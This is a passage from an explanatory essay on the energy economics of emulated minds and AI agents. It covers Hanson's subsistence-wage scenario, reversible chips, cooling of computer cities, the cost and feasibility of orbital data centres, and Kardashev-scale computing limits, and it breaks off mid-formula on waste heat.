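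Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth pushes wages down to what people need to survive. Bryan Caplan, an economist who criticized Hanson's book on Econlib (2016), agrees that the wages of emulated people would fall to this level. In another Econlib post, he writes that Malthus's model has failed for humans for centuries but would finally work for minds that people can copy like software.

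An emulation must pay for hardware, electricity and cooling to survive. Cheaper energy lowers the wage at which another copy is worth running, so energy prices help determine the population. They matter less if each copy spends more of its time working. Hanson expects most work to be done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it is over. He estimates that not having to pay for a spur's nights or holidays cuts the cost of work by a factor of two or three.

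Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same reasoning to digital minds in general. Software can be copied exactly and almost instantly, so the population can grow as fast as factories can build hardware, provided the minds earn enough to pay for it. As growth runs up against limited natural resources, wages could fall to what a machine needs to keep running, which might be too little for a person to live on. Shulman and Bostrom also expect owners to delete outdated minds often and run newer ones on the same hardware.

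They think digital minds will need few resources, and consider a case in which the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. Each mind would then use 1/120 of a person's energy, or about 21 watts, given the world average of 2.5 kilowatts per person. An AI agent that uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours for a day's work is already close to that, averaging 33 watts over 24 hours. An emulated brain drawing 14 megawatts would use nearly 700,000 times as much as the 21 watts.

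### What could stop the copying

Governments could limit the number of copies of emulated people. Hanson concedes that strong global regulation would prevent wages from falling, but thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. His own cities weaken that argument, because analysts already estimate data centres' power use from satellite images, and nobody could hide a city that takes in huge volumes of coolant. But small, efficient emulations scattered among ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

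If a few companies owned most of the hardware, they could hold back copies and charge well above running costs, so there would be fewer emulations and they would use less power in total. Even with competition, low wages would not make everyone poor. In Caplan's account on Econlib, biological humans live well because they own land, capital and large numbers of robots, while the machines earn only enough to subsist.

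Caplan's main complaint is that Hanson predicts how emulations will behave from how people behave, while also saying that employers will copy only a tiny, selected group. Caplan asks why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. If he is right, much of Hanson's social detail is wrong, but the energy argument gets stronger, because such workers would use less computing time for leisure.

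Demand for work could also run out. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a model in which each extra worker adds less when the supply of buildings, tools and other capital stays the same. AI workers can multiply as fast as factories make chips, so they could push wages down unless capital or technology grew to match. Copying would then stop when a new worker no longer earned its running costs, even if power stations had spare capacity. In Hanson's scenario, however, factories can make capital as quickly as they make workers.

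That answer is weakest for energy. If emulations began with one gigawatt and their power use doubled every month, after a year they would need 4 terawatts, more than the world's present electricity use. To sustain Hanson's growth rate, builders would have to add power stations many times faster than the record of about 170 gigawatts a year, or hardware efficiency would have to double nearly as often as the economy. Hanson expects much better hardware, but computing efficiency has never doubled anywhere near monthly.

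### Slower chips that waste less energy

An ordinary logic gate discards information each time it switches, and each discarded bit releases at least the heat set by the Landauer limit. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards, so a computer built from such gates can undo its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results, and recover most of the energy it used.

A reversible computer still loses some energy as heat. Hannah Earley, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calculated the loss in 2022 (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Changing the voltage in a wire heats the metal, and faster changes heat it more, so a slower reversible computer releases less heat in each operation. Halving the chip's speed halves both the energy wasted in each operation and the number of operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the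 work of one at full speed with half the power.

Running chips slowly means buying more of them. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, worked out the best compromise. Let p be the hourly price of one processor and the space it takes up, s its speed, and q the hourly price of energy and cooling for a processor at full speed. Since power rises with the square of speed, N processors cost N × (p + q × s²) and do N × s units of work. The cost of one unit of work is

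C = p/s + q × s

The cost per unit is lowest when p = q × s², which means the owner spends equal amounts on hardware and on energy and cooling. The cost is then 2√(pq).

Suppose a processor rents for $1 an hour and uses $4 of energy and cooling an hour at full speed. The table shows three ways to do the same amount of work.

| Speed of each processor | Processors needed | Total power | Hardware | Energy and cooling | Cost per hour |
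|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 100% | $1 | $4 | $5 |
| Half | 2 | 50% | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| A quarter | 4 | 25% | $4 | $1 | $5 |

Computing with reversible chips is cheapest at half speed. If energy and cooling doubled in price, the cheapest speed would drop to 35% of full speed, and the same work would cost 41% more but take 29% less energy. If processors became four times cheaper instead, the cheapest speed would be a quarter of full speed, and the same work would take half the energy. Cheaper processors raise total energy use with today's chips whenever people buy more computing, but with reversible chips they would do so only if the price elasticity of demand for computing were above 1.

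The formula also shows how strongly energy prices could affect the population. Suppose the elasticity of demand for emulated labour is 2. On reversible hardware, doubling the price of energy and cooling would raise running costs by 41% and halve the amount of work that employers buy. On rented H100 chips, electricity is only about 7% of the cost of running an emulation, so doubling its price would cut the work by about 13%.

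A brain does many things at once, so an operator can speed up an emulation by dividing its work among more processors, each running at the most economical speed. Hanson therefore expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Shulman and Bostrom agree that the cost would be close to proportional at low speeds, but expect each further increase in speed to cost more as hardware nears its limits. Once the work cannot be divided any further, each processor has to run faster, and its power use rises with the square of its speed.

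A computing device could also save energy while running fast. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* describes a scheme in which a device stores information in a particle's velocity as well as its position. The device has to run fast because it must finish each operation before heat from its surroundings scrambles the particle's motion. If engineers could build whole computers this way, Hanson's trade-off between speed and energy would no longer apply, but the researchers considered only a single operation, which swaps two bits.

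### Cooling a city of computers

Hanson expects that bringing energy into a city will be easier than removing heat. He can imagine thorium reactors and superconducting cables, but no better way to cool large amounts of hardware than pushing cold fluid past it. Since half the budget goes on energy and cooling, and much of that on pipes and the space they occupy, he concludes that pipes would fill about half the city. The pipes might bring in a slurry of ice and water and carry away nearly boiling water.

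Hanson argues that branching pipes, which divide into smaller and smaller ones like blood vessels, can cool a growing city with little overhead, even though its volume grows with the cube of its width and its surface only with the square. In the design he cites, the share of the city's volume taken up by pipes rises by the same amount each time that volume doubles. Suppose pipes fill 10% of a cube 100 metres on each side, and each doubling adds two percentage points. After 20 doublings the city would be about 10 kilometres on each side, and pipes would fill half of it.

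A larger city could gain more in productivity than it lost in space to extra pipes. If doubling the population raised the share of the city's volume filled by pipes from 50% to 52%, each cubic metre would have 4% less room for hardware. In today's cities, doubling the population makes each person about 10% more productive, and a similar gain for emulations would more than make up for the lost space. In this example, growth would stop being worthwhile when pipes filled about 78% of the city.

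A rule from biology is less favourable. In *Beyond Biology*, Moses and Forrest (2012) explain a theory by Geoffrey West and two colleagues that an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to its mass to the power of 3/4 because of its branching blood vessels. If the same rule governed cooling, a city with a million times the volume could remove only 1/32 as much heat per cubic metre. Under Hanson's rule, the same increase in volume reduces the space for hardware by less than half in the example above. In his post *City Travel Scaling*, Hanson cites his pipe designs as a reason to distrust West's explanation.

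Which rule applies depends on how fast water can move in wide pipes. When water flows slowly and smoothly, doubling both the width and the length of a pipe doubles the water's speed under the same pressure. The water takes no longer to get through, so each level of branching holds the same share of the city's volume, which gives Hanson's result. In a city's wide mains, the flow would be turbulent and friction would rise with the square of the speed. Doubling a pipe's width and length would then hardly increase the water's speed under the same pressure. By a simple estimate, the mains' share of the volume would grow about 1.7-fold each time the city doubled in width. Hanson writes that the design works for turbulent flow too, but by this estimate it would need much stronger pumps as the city grew.

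For cities of plausible size, finding enough cold water would be harder than fitting in the pipes. A city that used one terawatt, as much as about 600 sites like Colossus 2, would have to remove one terawatt of heat. A kilogram of slurry that is one-third ice absorbs about 500 kilojoules as it warms to near boiling, so the city would need 2,000 cubic metres a second, roughly the flow of the Rhine. At 5 metres a second, that would fit through pipes with a total cross-section of 400 square metres, a tiny part of a city a kilometre wide. If the water warmed by only 10 degrees, the city would need about 24,000 cubic metres a second, more than the average flow of the Mississippi. Making the ice would also take power, unless the climate was cold enough to freeze the water.

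Such a city would therefore need a cold sea or a very large river beside it, and Hanson limits his claim to places with big reservoirs of cool air or water. In *The Future Of Cities*, he predicts that most emulations would live in half a dozen or fewer huge cities, or even in one. Emulations need less space than people and are easier to move, so they lose less by crowding together. He thinks the main limit on today's largest cities may be political, because nations don't want a neighbour's city to absorb their activity. He also expects most existing cities to refuse the rapid changes emulations would need, and American voters' rejection of data centres in November 2026 suggests he is right.

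### Today's hardware against the scenario

Renting the chips to run an emulated brain would cost about $40,000 an hour, and it would have to become 800 times cheaper to compete with a person who earns $50 an hour. Computing power per dollar is rising 49% a year, and at that rate the cost would fall that far in about 17 years. It could take longer, because an emulation needs memory more than arithmetic.

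AI agents are a more serious competitor to emulations. Eight hours of emulated work would cost about $320,000, while the 10 million tokens an agent needs for a day's work cost around $10. Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other AI was halfway to human abilities, but agents are already doing skilled work, and nobody has fully emulated even a worm. His argument about wages still applies to any worker that companies can copy cheaply, and AI agents fit that description better than emulations do.

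Today's chips also behave differently from the hardware Hanson assumes. An emulation must keep its 2 petabytes of synapse data in memory at any speed, so slowing it down saves few chips unless the operator moves the data to slower, cheaper storage. Speeding it up soon requires more chips, because memory traffic rises in proportion to speed. At 1,000 times human speed, spikes reaching all of a brain's synapses would generate 11 exabytes of traffic a second. At the speeds H100 memory reaches on such scattered data, the emulation would need 12 to 37 million H100s, drawing 9 to 26 gigawatts. The high end is close to the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

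Reversible hardware is at an early stage. Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded and where she is now chief technical officer, is working on prototype chips, according to Physics World's *Reversible computing could help solve AI’s looming energy crisis*. Vaire plans to make its chips with standard CMOS processes and describes "near-zero energy" computing as a visionary goal. AI is the most promising use because it already divides its work among many processors. Slow chips might also need less cooling, so builders could pack them closer together and save energy on moving data.

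At present prices, few buyers would want to use more chips to save power. Equipment at Colossus 2 costs about eight times as much per year as electricity, so doubling the number of chips to halve the power would add $7.6 million a year per megawatt and save less than $0.5 million of electricity. Even if the site could get no more power, filling the freed half-megawatt with new chips would earn only $1 million to $2 million a year after the cost of those chips.

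Emulations are better suited to reversible computing because they need so many chips for memory that their arithmetic uses only 23% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. If the arithmetic circuits were reversible and the chips cost the same, the circuits could run at about a quarter of full speed without any extra chips, and each operation would use about a quarter as much energy. The energy for moving data in and out of memory would not fall unless the memory became reversible too.

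Hanson predicted in 2013 that reversible designs would take over after about 2035, when the energy of an ordinary gate operation would reach the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit. Conventional chips may stop improving at around that time because, at gains of 29% to 40% a year, their energy efficiency would reach the estimated CMOS ceiling between the late 2030s and the early 2040s. At that ceiling, one 16-bit operation would still use as much energy as the minimum for erasing about a million bits, so engineers could look for savings in other irreversible hardware before they had to turn to reversible chips.

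## Data centres in orbit

Hanson's cities would need a cold sea or a large river to carry away their heat, and large campuses can wait years for a grid connection. Several companies hope to avoid such problems by putting computers on satellites that run on sunlight and radiate their heat into space. A mind would need as much power there as on the ground, so the case for orbit rests on supplying that power cheaply and quickly. That depends mostly on the launch price per kilogram, which would have to fall about 15-fold.

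### What SpaceX and Google have proposed

SpaceX unveiled its first design, a satellite called AI1, in June 2026. Some reports give its power as 120 kilowatts and others as 150. Musk explains in Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) that the chips can use 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. AI1 would span 70 metres, slightly more than a Boeing 747. Kenney (2026) reports in *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* that Musk compares its computing power to that of one rack of Nvidia's GB300 processors. SpaceX plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027.

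In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links in the United States, to approve up to one million data-centre satellites. It also asked for an exemption from the usual launch deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November but required SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX now has about 11,000 satellites in orbit.

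Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Its satellites would carry Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and fly within about a kilometre of each other so that fast lasers could link them. Google concluded that neither physics nor cost rules the idea out, but that engineers still have to solve problems with heat, reliability and communication with the ground (Via Satellite, *Google Targets In-Space Computing With 'Project Suncatcher' Moonshot*, 2025). A fridge-sized prototype, built with the satellite company Planet, reached orbit on 1 October 2026. It carries four TPUs and will test how radiation and extreme temperatures affect them (Rojas, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, 2026).

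SpaceX and Tesla also plan a chip factory in Texas called Terafab. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* gives its floor space as 100 million square feet and the initial investment as $16.8 billion. The target is to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, with up to 80% of them going to space. The terawatt and 80% figures come from a weak source, *Elon Musk's $25B Chip Factory Should Terrify TSMC*, a video summary posted on an internet forum by SmokingJoe (2026).

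A million satellites running at 120 kilowatts each would use 120 gigawatts, slightly more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use on average in 2030. Reaching a terawatt would take more than eight million such satellites.

### Sunlight almost all the time

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it rarely enters Earth's shadow. The orbit is sun-synchronous, which means that its plane turns once a year and so keeps facing the Sun. Earth's equatorial bulge causes this turning, and the orbit's altitude and tilt set its rate.

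Panels in a dawn-dusk orbit receive an average of about 1,220 to 1,290 watts per square metre. At a good site on the ground, night, weather and the atmosphere cut the average to between 270 and 410 watts. The same panel therefore collects three to five times as much energy in orbit.

About half of SpaceX's proposed satellites might not get near-constant sunlight. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives a sample layout with 499,500 of 998,240 satellites in orbits tilted about 30 degrees from the equator. Satellites there can spend up to about a third of each orbit in shadow. An AI1 satellite in one of these orbits might average only 100 kilowatts, less than its chips can use, and would need batteries that could survive about 15 charge cycles a day.

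### Losing heat without air or water

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. A flat panel that radiates from both faces sheds

P = 2εσT⁴A

where A is the area of the panel, T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10^-8) and ε is the emissivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the surface radiates. With white paint that has an emissivity of 0.92, a panel at 330 K (57°C) sheds about 1.2 kilowatts per square metre. At 20°C it sheds only 0.77, because the heat rises with the fourth power of the temperature.

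The panel also absorbs about 60 watts per square metre from Earth's infrared radiation and the sunlight Earth reflects. Direct sunlight adds about 120 more if the panel faces the Sun, so SpaceX plans to keep AI1's radiator edge-on to the Sun.

SpaceX designed that 110-square-metre radiator to shed about 1,400 watts per square metre, or 154 kilowatts in total, which is just enough for the satellite's peak. If its surface has the same emissivity as white paint, it would have to run at about 71°C at the peak and 51°C at the sustained 120 kilowatts. Chips slow down at about 85°C. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) expect the coolant to be useful only up to 40 to 60°C. AI1's radiator therefore looks adequate for average use but tight at the peak.

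| | Power | Radiator at 330 K | Solar panel at 250 W per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite | 120 kW | about 100 m² | 480 m² |
| One million satellites | 120 GW | about 100 km² | 480 km² |
| 8.3 million satellites | 1 TW | about 800 km² | 4,000 km² |

SpaceX designed AI1's solar array to generate 250 watts per square metre, about 18% of the power in the sunlight that reaches it. Panels that converted a quarter of the sunlight would have to cover about 3,000 square kilometres to generate a terawatt.

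Data centres in orbit would have to radiate away their heat, which critics often call a fatal flaw. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so enough of them to shed a gigawatt would weigh 77,000 tonnes. Parrack and Moorhouse think thin carbon-fibre panels running at 20 to 40°C could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 2,800 and 5,700 tonnes. Cooling would then cost less than it does on Earth. Nobody has flown such a radiator, although NASA's ground tests of carbon panels imply about 90 watts per kilogram.

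A reader of *Will we really put data centers in space*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out a small error in their calculation. They had assumed that white paint reflects Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well absorbs it equally well. The correction reduces the heat shed at 20°C by about 8% but doesn't change the conclusion.

### The price of a kilogram

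Parrack and Moorhouse put the present cost of reaching orbit at about $1,500 per kilogram. They estimate that if it fell to about $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth. At about $100, a whole orbital data centre would cost the same as one on the ground, and near $50, power in orbit would be cheaper than power from any source on Earth.

They expect these prices only from Starship, SpaceX's newest rocket. They estimate that a launch would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX threw away the whole rocket after each flight, about $230 if it reused only the lower stage ten times, about $93 if it reused both stages ten times, and about $51 if it reused both 25 times. SpaceX typically flies the lower stage of its older Falcon rocket about 15 times. By early 2026 it had reflown one of Starship's lower stages but had never recovered an upper stage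 for reuse, mainly because the heat shield must survive re-entry without costly repairs. Starship was still making test flights in November.

The next table gives their cost estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years. Each includes $25.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment.

| Where the computers are | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
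| Earth, own solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, own solar with batteries only | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, a data centre in orbit saves only 7% compared with one on the grid. If computing equipment built for space cost 10% more than ordinary equipment, the saving would disappear. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume servers 17% and 54% lighter than those on Earth.

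Consultants are less optimistic. Bain estimates that an orbital data centre would cost about 50% more per kilowatt today than one on Earth, and might become cheaper by the mid-2030s. Thunder Said Energy's *Data centers in space* forecasts twice the cost of a site on Earth. BCG puts today's cost at 2.5 to 3 times as much, and doubts that orbit will ever compete on price.

Much of this disagreement could come from different assumptions about the satellites' weight. In one of their forecasts, Parrack and Moorhouse expect 1,095 Starship flights to carry 4 gigawatts, or about 41 kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per tonne for AI1, so at 150 kilowatts the satellite would weigh about 2.1 tonnes, or 18 kilograms per sustained kilowatt. At today's launch price, launching a gigawatt would cost $27 billion at SpaceX's weight and $62 billion at Parrack and Moorhouse's. Launch and chips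 together would cost 1.4 to 2.3 times as much as a complete site on the grid, not counting the cost of building the satellites.

SpaceX's weight for AI1 looks hard to reach. By the same analysis, 150 kilowatts of solar arrays of the type planned for the newest Starlink satellites would weigh 1.6 tonnes, and a radiator of AI1's size would add 0.4 tonnes in the heavier of the two designs. That would leave only about 100 kilograms for the chips, frame and thrusters. With the lightest arrays and radiators in the analysis, about a tonne would remain.

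### Solar power in orbit or on the ground

A solar plant on the ground can supply a data centre day and night if it has enough batteries or a backup generator. Parrack and Moorhouse compare two such plants with Starlink-type panels in orbit. One has 80 hours of battery storage to get through long spells of bad weather, and the other has 12 hours of storage and a gas turbine that runs 10% of the time. The grid row in the table uses the price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed for Colossus 2.

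| Source of one kilowatt, day and night, for five years | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ground solar, 80 hours of batteries | $20,300 |
| Ground solar, 12 hours of batteries, gas turbine | $5,600 |
| Grid electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $3,500 |
| Orbital solar at $1,500 per kilogram | $27,500 |
| Orbital solar at $250 per kilogram | $5,600 |
| Orbital solar at $100 per kilogram | $3,000 |
| Orbital solar at $50 per kilogram | $2,100 |

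The $250 threshold is the launch price at which orbit costs the same as the plant with the gas turbine. The price would have to fall to about $130 to match the grid, but only to about $1,090, not far below today's price, to match the plant that relies only on batteries. One LessWrong commenter argued that the choice depends on whether batteries are cheaper than launches. If batteries fell from $175 to $50 per kilowatt-hour, the break-even price against the battery-only plant would drop to about $520, still more than twice the $250 threshold.

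The comparison favours orbit because it charges the full price of the ground plant to five years of use. Solar panels and turbines can last 20 years or more, while the satellites would need replacing after five. If the owner spread the cost of the plant with the gas turbine over 20 years at 10% interest, five years of power would cost about $2,600, and orbit would break even at about $80 per kilogram instead of $250. For the battery-only plant, the break-even price would be about $450 if the batteries also lasted 20 years, and higher if they wore out sooner. (The estimates for whole data centres do spread the cost of buildings and power plants over 20 years.)

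The type of power plant used on the ground therefore matters more than the price of batteries. A company that can get a gas turbine has little reason to put a data centre in orbit until launches cost less than $100 per kilogram. But large turbines are scarce, and a company that can get neither a turbine nor a grid connection might pay more for power in orbit.

Putting data centres in orbit would save land. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that solar plants on Earth for 100 gigawatts of data centres would cover 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. The same capacity in orbit would need about 400 square kilometres of panels.

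### Chips that nobody can replace

Technicians on Earth routinely replace failed chips. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, and Parrack and Moorhouse derive an annual failure rate of about 9% per chip from Meta's data. Counting all 419 failures would give 17%, so the 9% probably excludes faults that did not disable a chip. Without replacements, a satellite losing 9% of its chips a year loses 38% of its computing power in five years. The panels and radiators that served the failed chips are then wasted, which adds 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware other than chips.

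To make up for failures, an operator would need about 25% more hardware at the start to keep the same average output over five years, or 60% more to have full output on the last day. Radiation and repeated heating and cooling could raise the failure rate, while the absence of dust and humidity could lower it. No one has run enough chips in orbit to know the net effect.

When better chips become available, the owner of a data centre on Earth can install them and keep the buildings and the power supply, but the owner of a satellite has to launch a new satellite. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Will we really put data centers in space* raised the opposite case, in which old chips are still worth running after five years. Data centres on Earth have the advantage in that case too, because the satellite reaches the end of its life by then.

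### Which work suits a satellite

Laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres, far too little for training, which requires chips to exchange results constantly. Google's plan to fly satellites close together might raise that to 1 or 2 terabits a second for each pair of lasers, but the satellites would have to hold a tight formation and aim their lasers precisely. Starcloud, a start-up that launched an Nvidia H100 into orbit in 2025, wants to dock modules of about 40 megawatts to a single large station. This would avoid the bandwidth problem but require assembly in space on a scale that no one has tried.

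Running AI agents needs much less communication. At the 69 watts per session that Luo and colleagues measured, one AI1 could serve about 1,700 sessions. Together they would produce about 130,000 tokens a second, or roughly half a megabyte of text, which one ordinary laser link could easily carry. The signal takes only a few milliseconds to reach the ground, and each session runs independently of the others. At 350 watts for an agent doing one person's work, a satellite would support about 340 agents, and a million satellites about 340 million.

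An emulated brain would be harder to run. Its 2 petabytes of synapse data would fill about 100 satellites if each carried a GB300 rack with 72 chips. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so if each neuron fired once a second, the spikes would produce about 3.2 terabits of data a second. Each neuron has about 2,000 synapses, and if these were scattered at random, nearly every satellite would need to receive nearly every spike. This traffic is more than 30 times what the best present links carry, though two or three of Google's proposed links could handle it. Keeping densely connected neurons on the same satellite would reduce the traffic.

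### Radiation and debris

Radiation gradually damages chips and flips bits in their memory. Google tested a TPU with a proton beam and saw the first memory irregularities at 2,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. It saw no permanent failures up to 15,000 rads. A chip in a shielded satellite at 550 kilometres would absorb about 750 rads in five years. Bit flips also look manageable for agents, since Google measured about one uncorrectable error per 10 million requests. In training, however, a corrupted number might spread through the model.

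The margin disappears at higher altitudes. At 800 kilometres the radiation dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year, and Parrack and Moorhouse expect chips between 800 and 1,000 kilometres to start degrading within one or two years. SpaceX's sample layout puts slightly more than half of its satellites between 946 and 1,002 kilometres. Thicker shielding could help. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that a 20-millimetre shell would cost about $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram, compared with $9 million for the chips inside. That implies a shell of about 400 kilograms, which would add nearly a fifth to AI1's claimed weight.

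Debris might be a bigger problem. Thunder Said Energy considers it the biggest potential barrier to orbital data centres, because the solar arrays are so large. Parrack and Moorhouse reply that debris has caused no confirmed failure in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation, and that SpaceX's satellites dodge other objects about 300,000 times a year. But that failure record is statistically consistent with a risk of up to about one in 9,000 per satellite per year. At the upper end, debris would destroy about 110 satellites a year in a constellation of a million. A small fragment could also puncture AI1's liquid-filled radiator, so SpaceX plans to add shielding and spare pumping loops.

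Fragments from a destroyed satellite could hit others, and in the worst case a chain reaction of collisions would make whole bands of altitude unusable. Amazon, which is building a rival constellation, warned the FCC of a "wall of satellites". SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres and that it has only one inactive satellite in orbit. The volume figure is not very reassuring, because satellites cross one another's paths at several kilometres a second. SpaceX's record of removing old satellites is better evidence, but it comes from a fleet about a hundredth the size.

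### Enough rockets, satellites and chips

No factory yet mass-produces data-centre satellites. Parrack and Moorhouse expect companies to solve this by the time launches become cheap, in three to five years. SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, and it plans to produce AI satellites and solar cells at a new factory in Bastrop, Texas, by the end of 2027. But reaching a million satellites by 2040 would take an average of about 70,000 a year. If each lasted five years, maintaining that number would then take 200,000 replacements a year.

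At SpaceX's claimed weight, a Starship carrying 150 tonnes could launch 70 satellites at a time. Launching the million satellites would take about 14,000 flights, and replacing them would take nearly 3,000 flights a year. American regulators currently allow at most 145 Starship launches a year, enough to put 0.5 gigawatts in orbit by Forethought's weights or 1.2 gigawatts by SpaceX's. Colossus 2 alone added a gigawatt in the year to October 2026. In Forethought's slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts reach orbit in 2031, while in its fast scenario up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. Parrack and Moorhouse doubt that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030.

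Old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere and leave aluminium oxide there, which may damage the ozone layer. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that 100 gigawatts of orbital data centres would leave 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the satellite networks that companies now plan. SpaceX promises to deploy its satellites in phases and monitor the effects. The American Astronomical Society objects that SpaceX's constellation would also spoil observations of the night sky. Smith reports that the FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction.

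Chips may run short before rockets do. SpaceX has acknowledged that it can't get enough of them for its orbital plans, according to Kenney, and AI1 accepts chips from any maker partly for that reason. Terafab aims to make a terawatt of chips a year, which Shiller estimates is about 200 times the power of all the AI chips made in 2025. If 80% of Terafab's chips went to space, SpaceX would have to launch nearly seven million satellites a year, on about 260 Starship flights a day.

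## Computing with the energy of a planet or a star

The most ambitious plans for digital minds are based on how much thinking the entire energy supply of a planet or star could power. On Earth, waste heat would become a problem long before computers used all the available sunlight. Around the Sun, the main problems would be finding enough material for the computers and keeping them cool.

### The Kardashev scale

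In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked possible civilisations by the power they use, to judge which ones astronomers could detect. A Type I civilisation uses roughly the energy that its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later replaced these steps with a continuous index,

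K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity's 20 terawatts gives a K of 0.73. That sounds close to Type I, but each 0.1 on the index is a tenfold increase in power, and Type I would need 500 times as much as people use now.

Sharma calculates how much computation each type of civilisation could support. The next table gives the results if all the power goes to computing at 10^12 FLOP per joule. Sharma counts one brain as 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain-equivalent used in earlier sections, so the last column converts the counts to the earlier unit.

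| Civilisation | Power | FLOP/s | Sharma's brain units | Brain-equivalents of 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth today (K = 0.73) | 2 × 10^13 W | 2 × 10^25 | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| Type I | 10^16 W | 10^28 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 3.8 × 10^38 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| Type III | 4 × 10^37 W | 4 × 10^49 | 4 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^34 |

Sharma regards everything beyond Type I as a thought experiment. The 10^16 watts for Type I is a round number, about a seventeenth of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

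### Does energy limit machine thought?

Sharma concludes that physical capacity "is not what binds", and that the important question is who gets access to the computing. This is true in one sense, because data centres use about 0.24% of the world's primary energy and people could run far more computers if they gave up other uses of energy.

Sharma uses one brain unit for every person as a benchmark goal. Ten billion people with 10^16 FLOP/s each would need 10^26 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, that would take 100 terawatts, five times the world's primary energy use and 29 times its electricity use. With the smaller brain-equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it would still take 10 terawatts, about three times the world's electricity use.

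More efficient chips would change this, and Sharma gives three scenarios for 2035. The table adds the yearly improvement each would require from 2026.

| Sharma's scenario | FLOP per joule in 2035 | Improvement needed each year | Power for one brain unit per person | Share of today's primary energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10^13 | 29% | 10 TW | 50% |
| Better | 10^14 | 67% | 1 TW | 5% |
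| Optimistic | 10^15 | 115% | 0.1 TW | 0.5% |

Only the first scenario is in line with the 29% to 40% annual improvement that chips have achieved. Even at 40%, one unit per person in 2035 would take about 5 terawatts, more than all the electricity people use today. Chips at the estimated 16-bit CMOS ceiling would need only a third of a terawatt, but chips improving at recent rates would not reach that ceiling by 2035.

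Sharma accepts that energy would remain the constraint if efficiency stalled. In Sharma's example, if the computation used in the largest training runs keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, one run in 2035 will take about 2.5 × 10^31 operations. At today's efficiency, that run would use 7,000 TWh, a quarter of the world's annual electricity. Energy therefore limits machine thought for at least the next decade, although better chips could later remove that limit for a population of billions of digital minds.

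### The heat limit on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The heat from burning coal or splitting atoms adds to what the planet receives from the Sun, and Earth must warm slightly to radiate it away. Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so today's energy use of 20 terawatts adds 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the 2.7 watts per square metre that greenhouse gases from human activity add.

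If people released 510 terawatts, waste heat would add 1 watt per square metre. Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so it would have to radiate 0.42% more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a quarter of that increase in temperature is enough, or 0.105% of 288 kelvins, which is 0.3°C. For larger amounts of heat, Balbi and Lingam's formula is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

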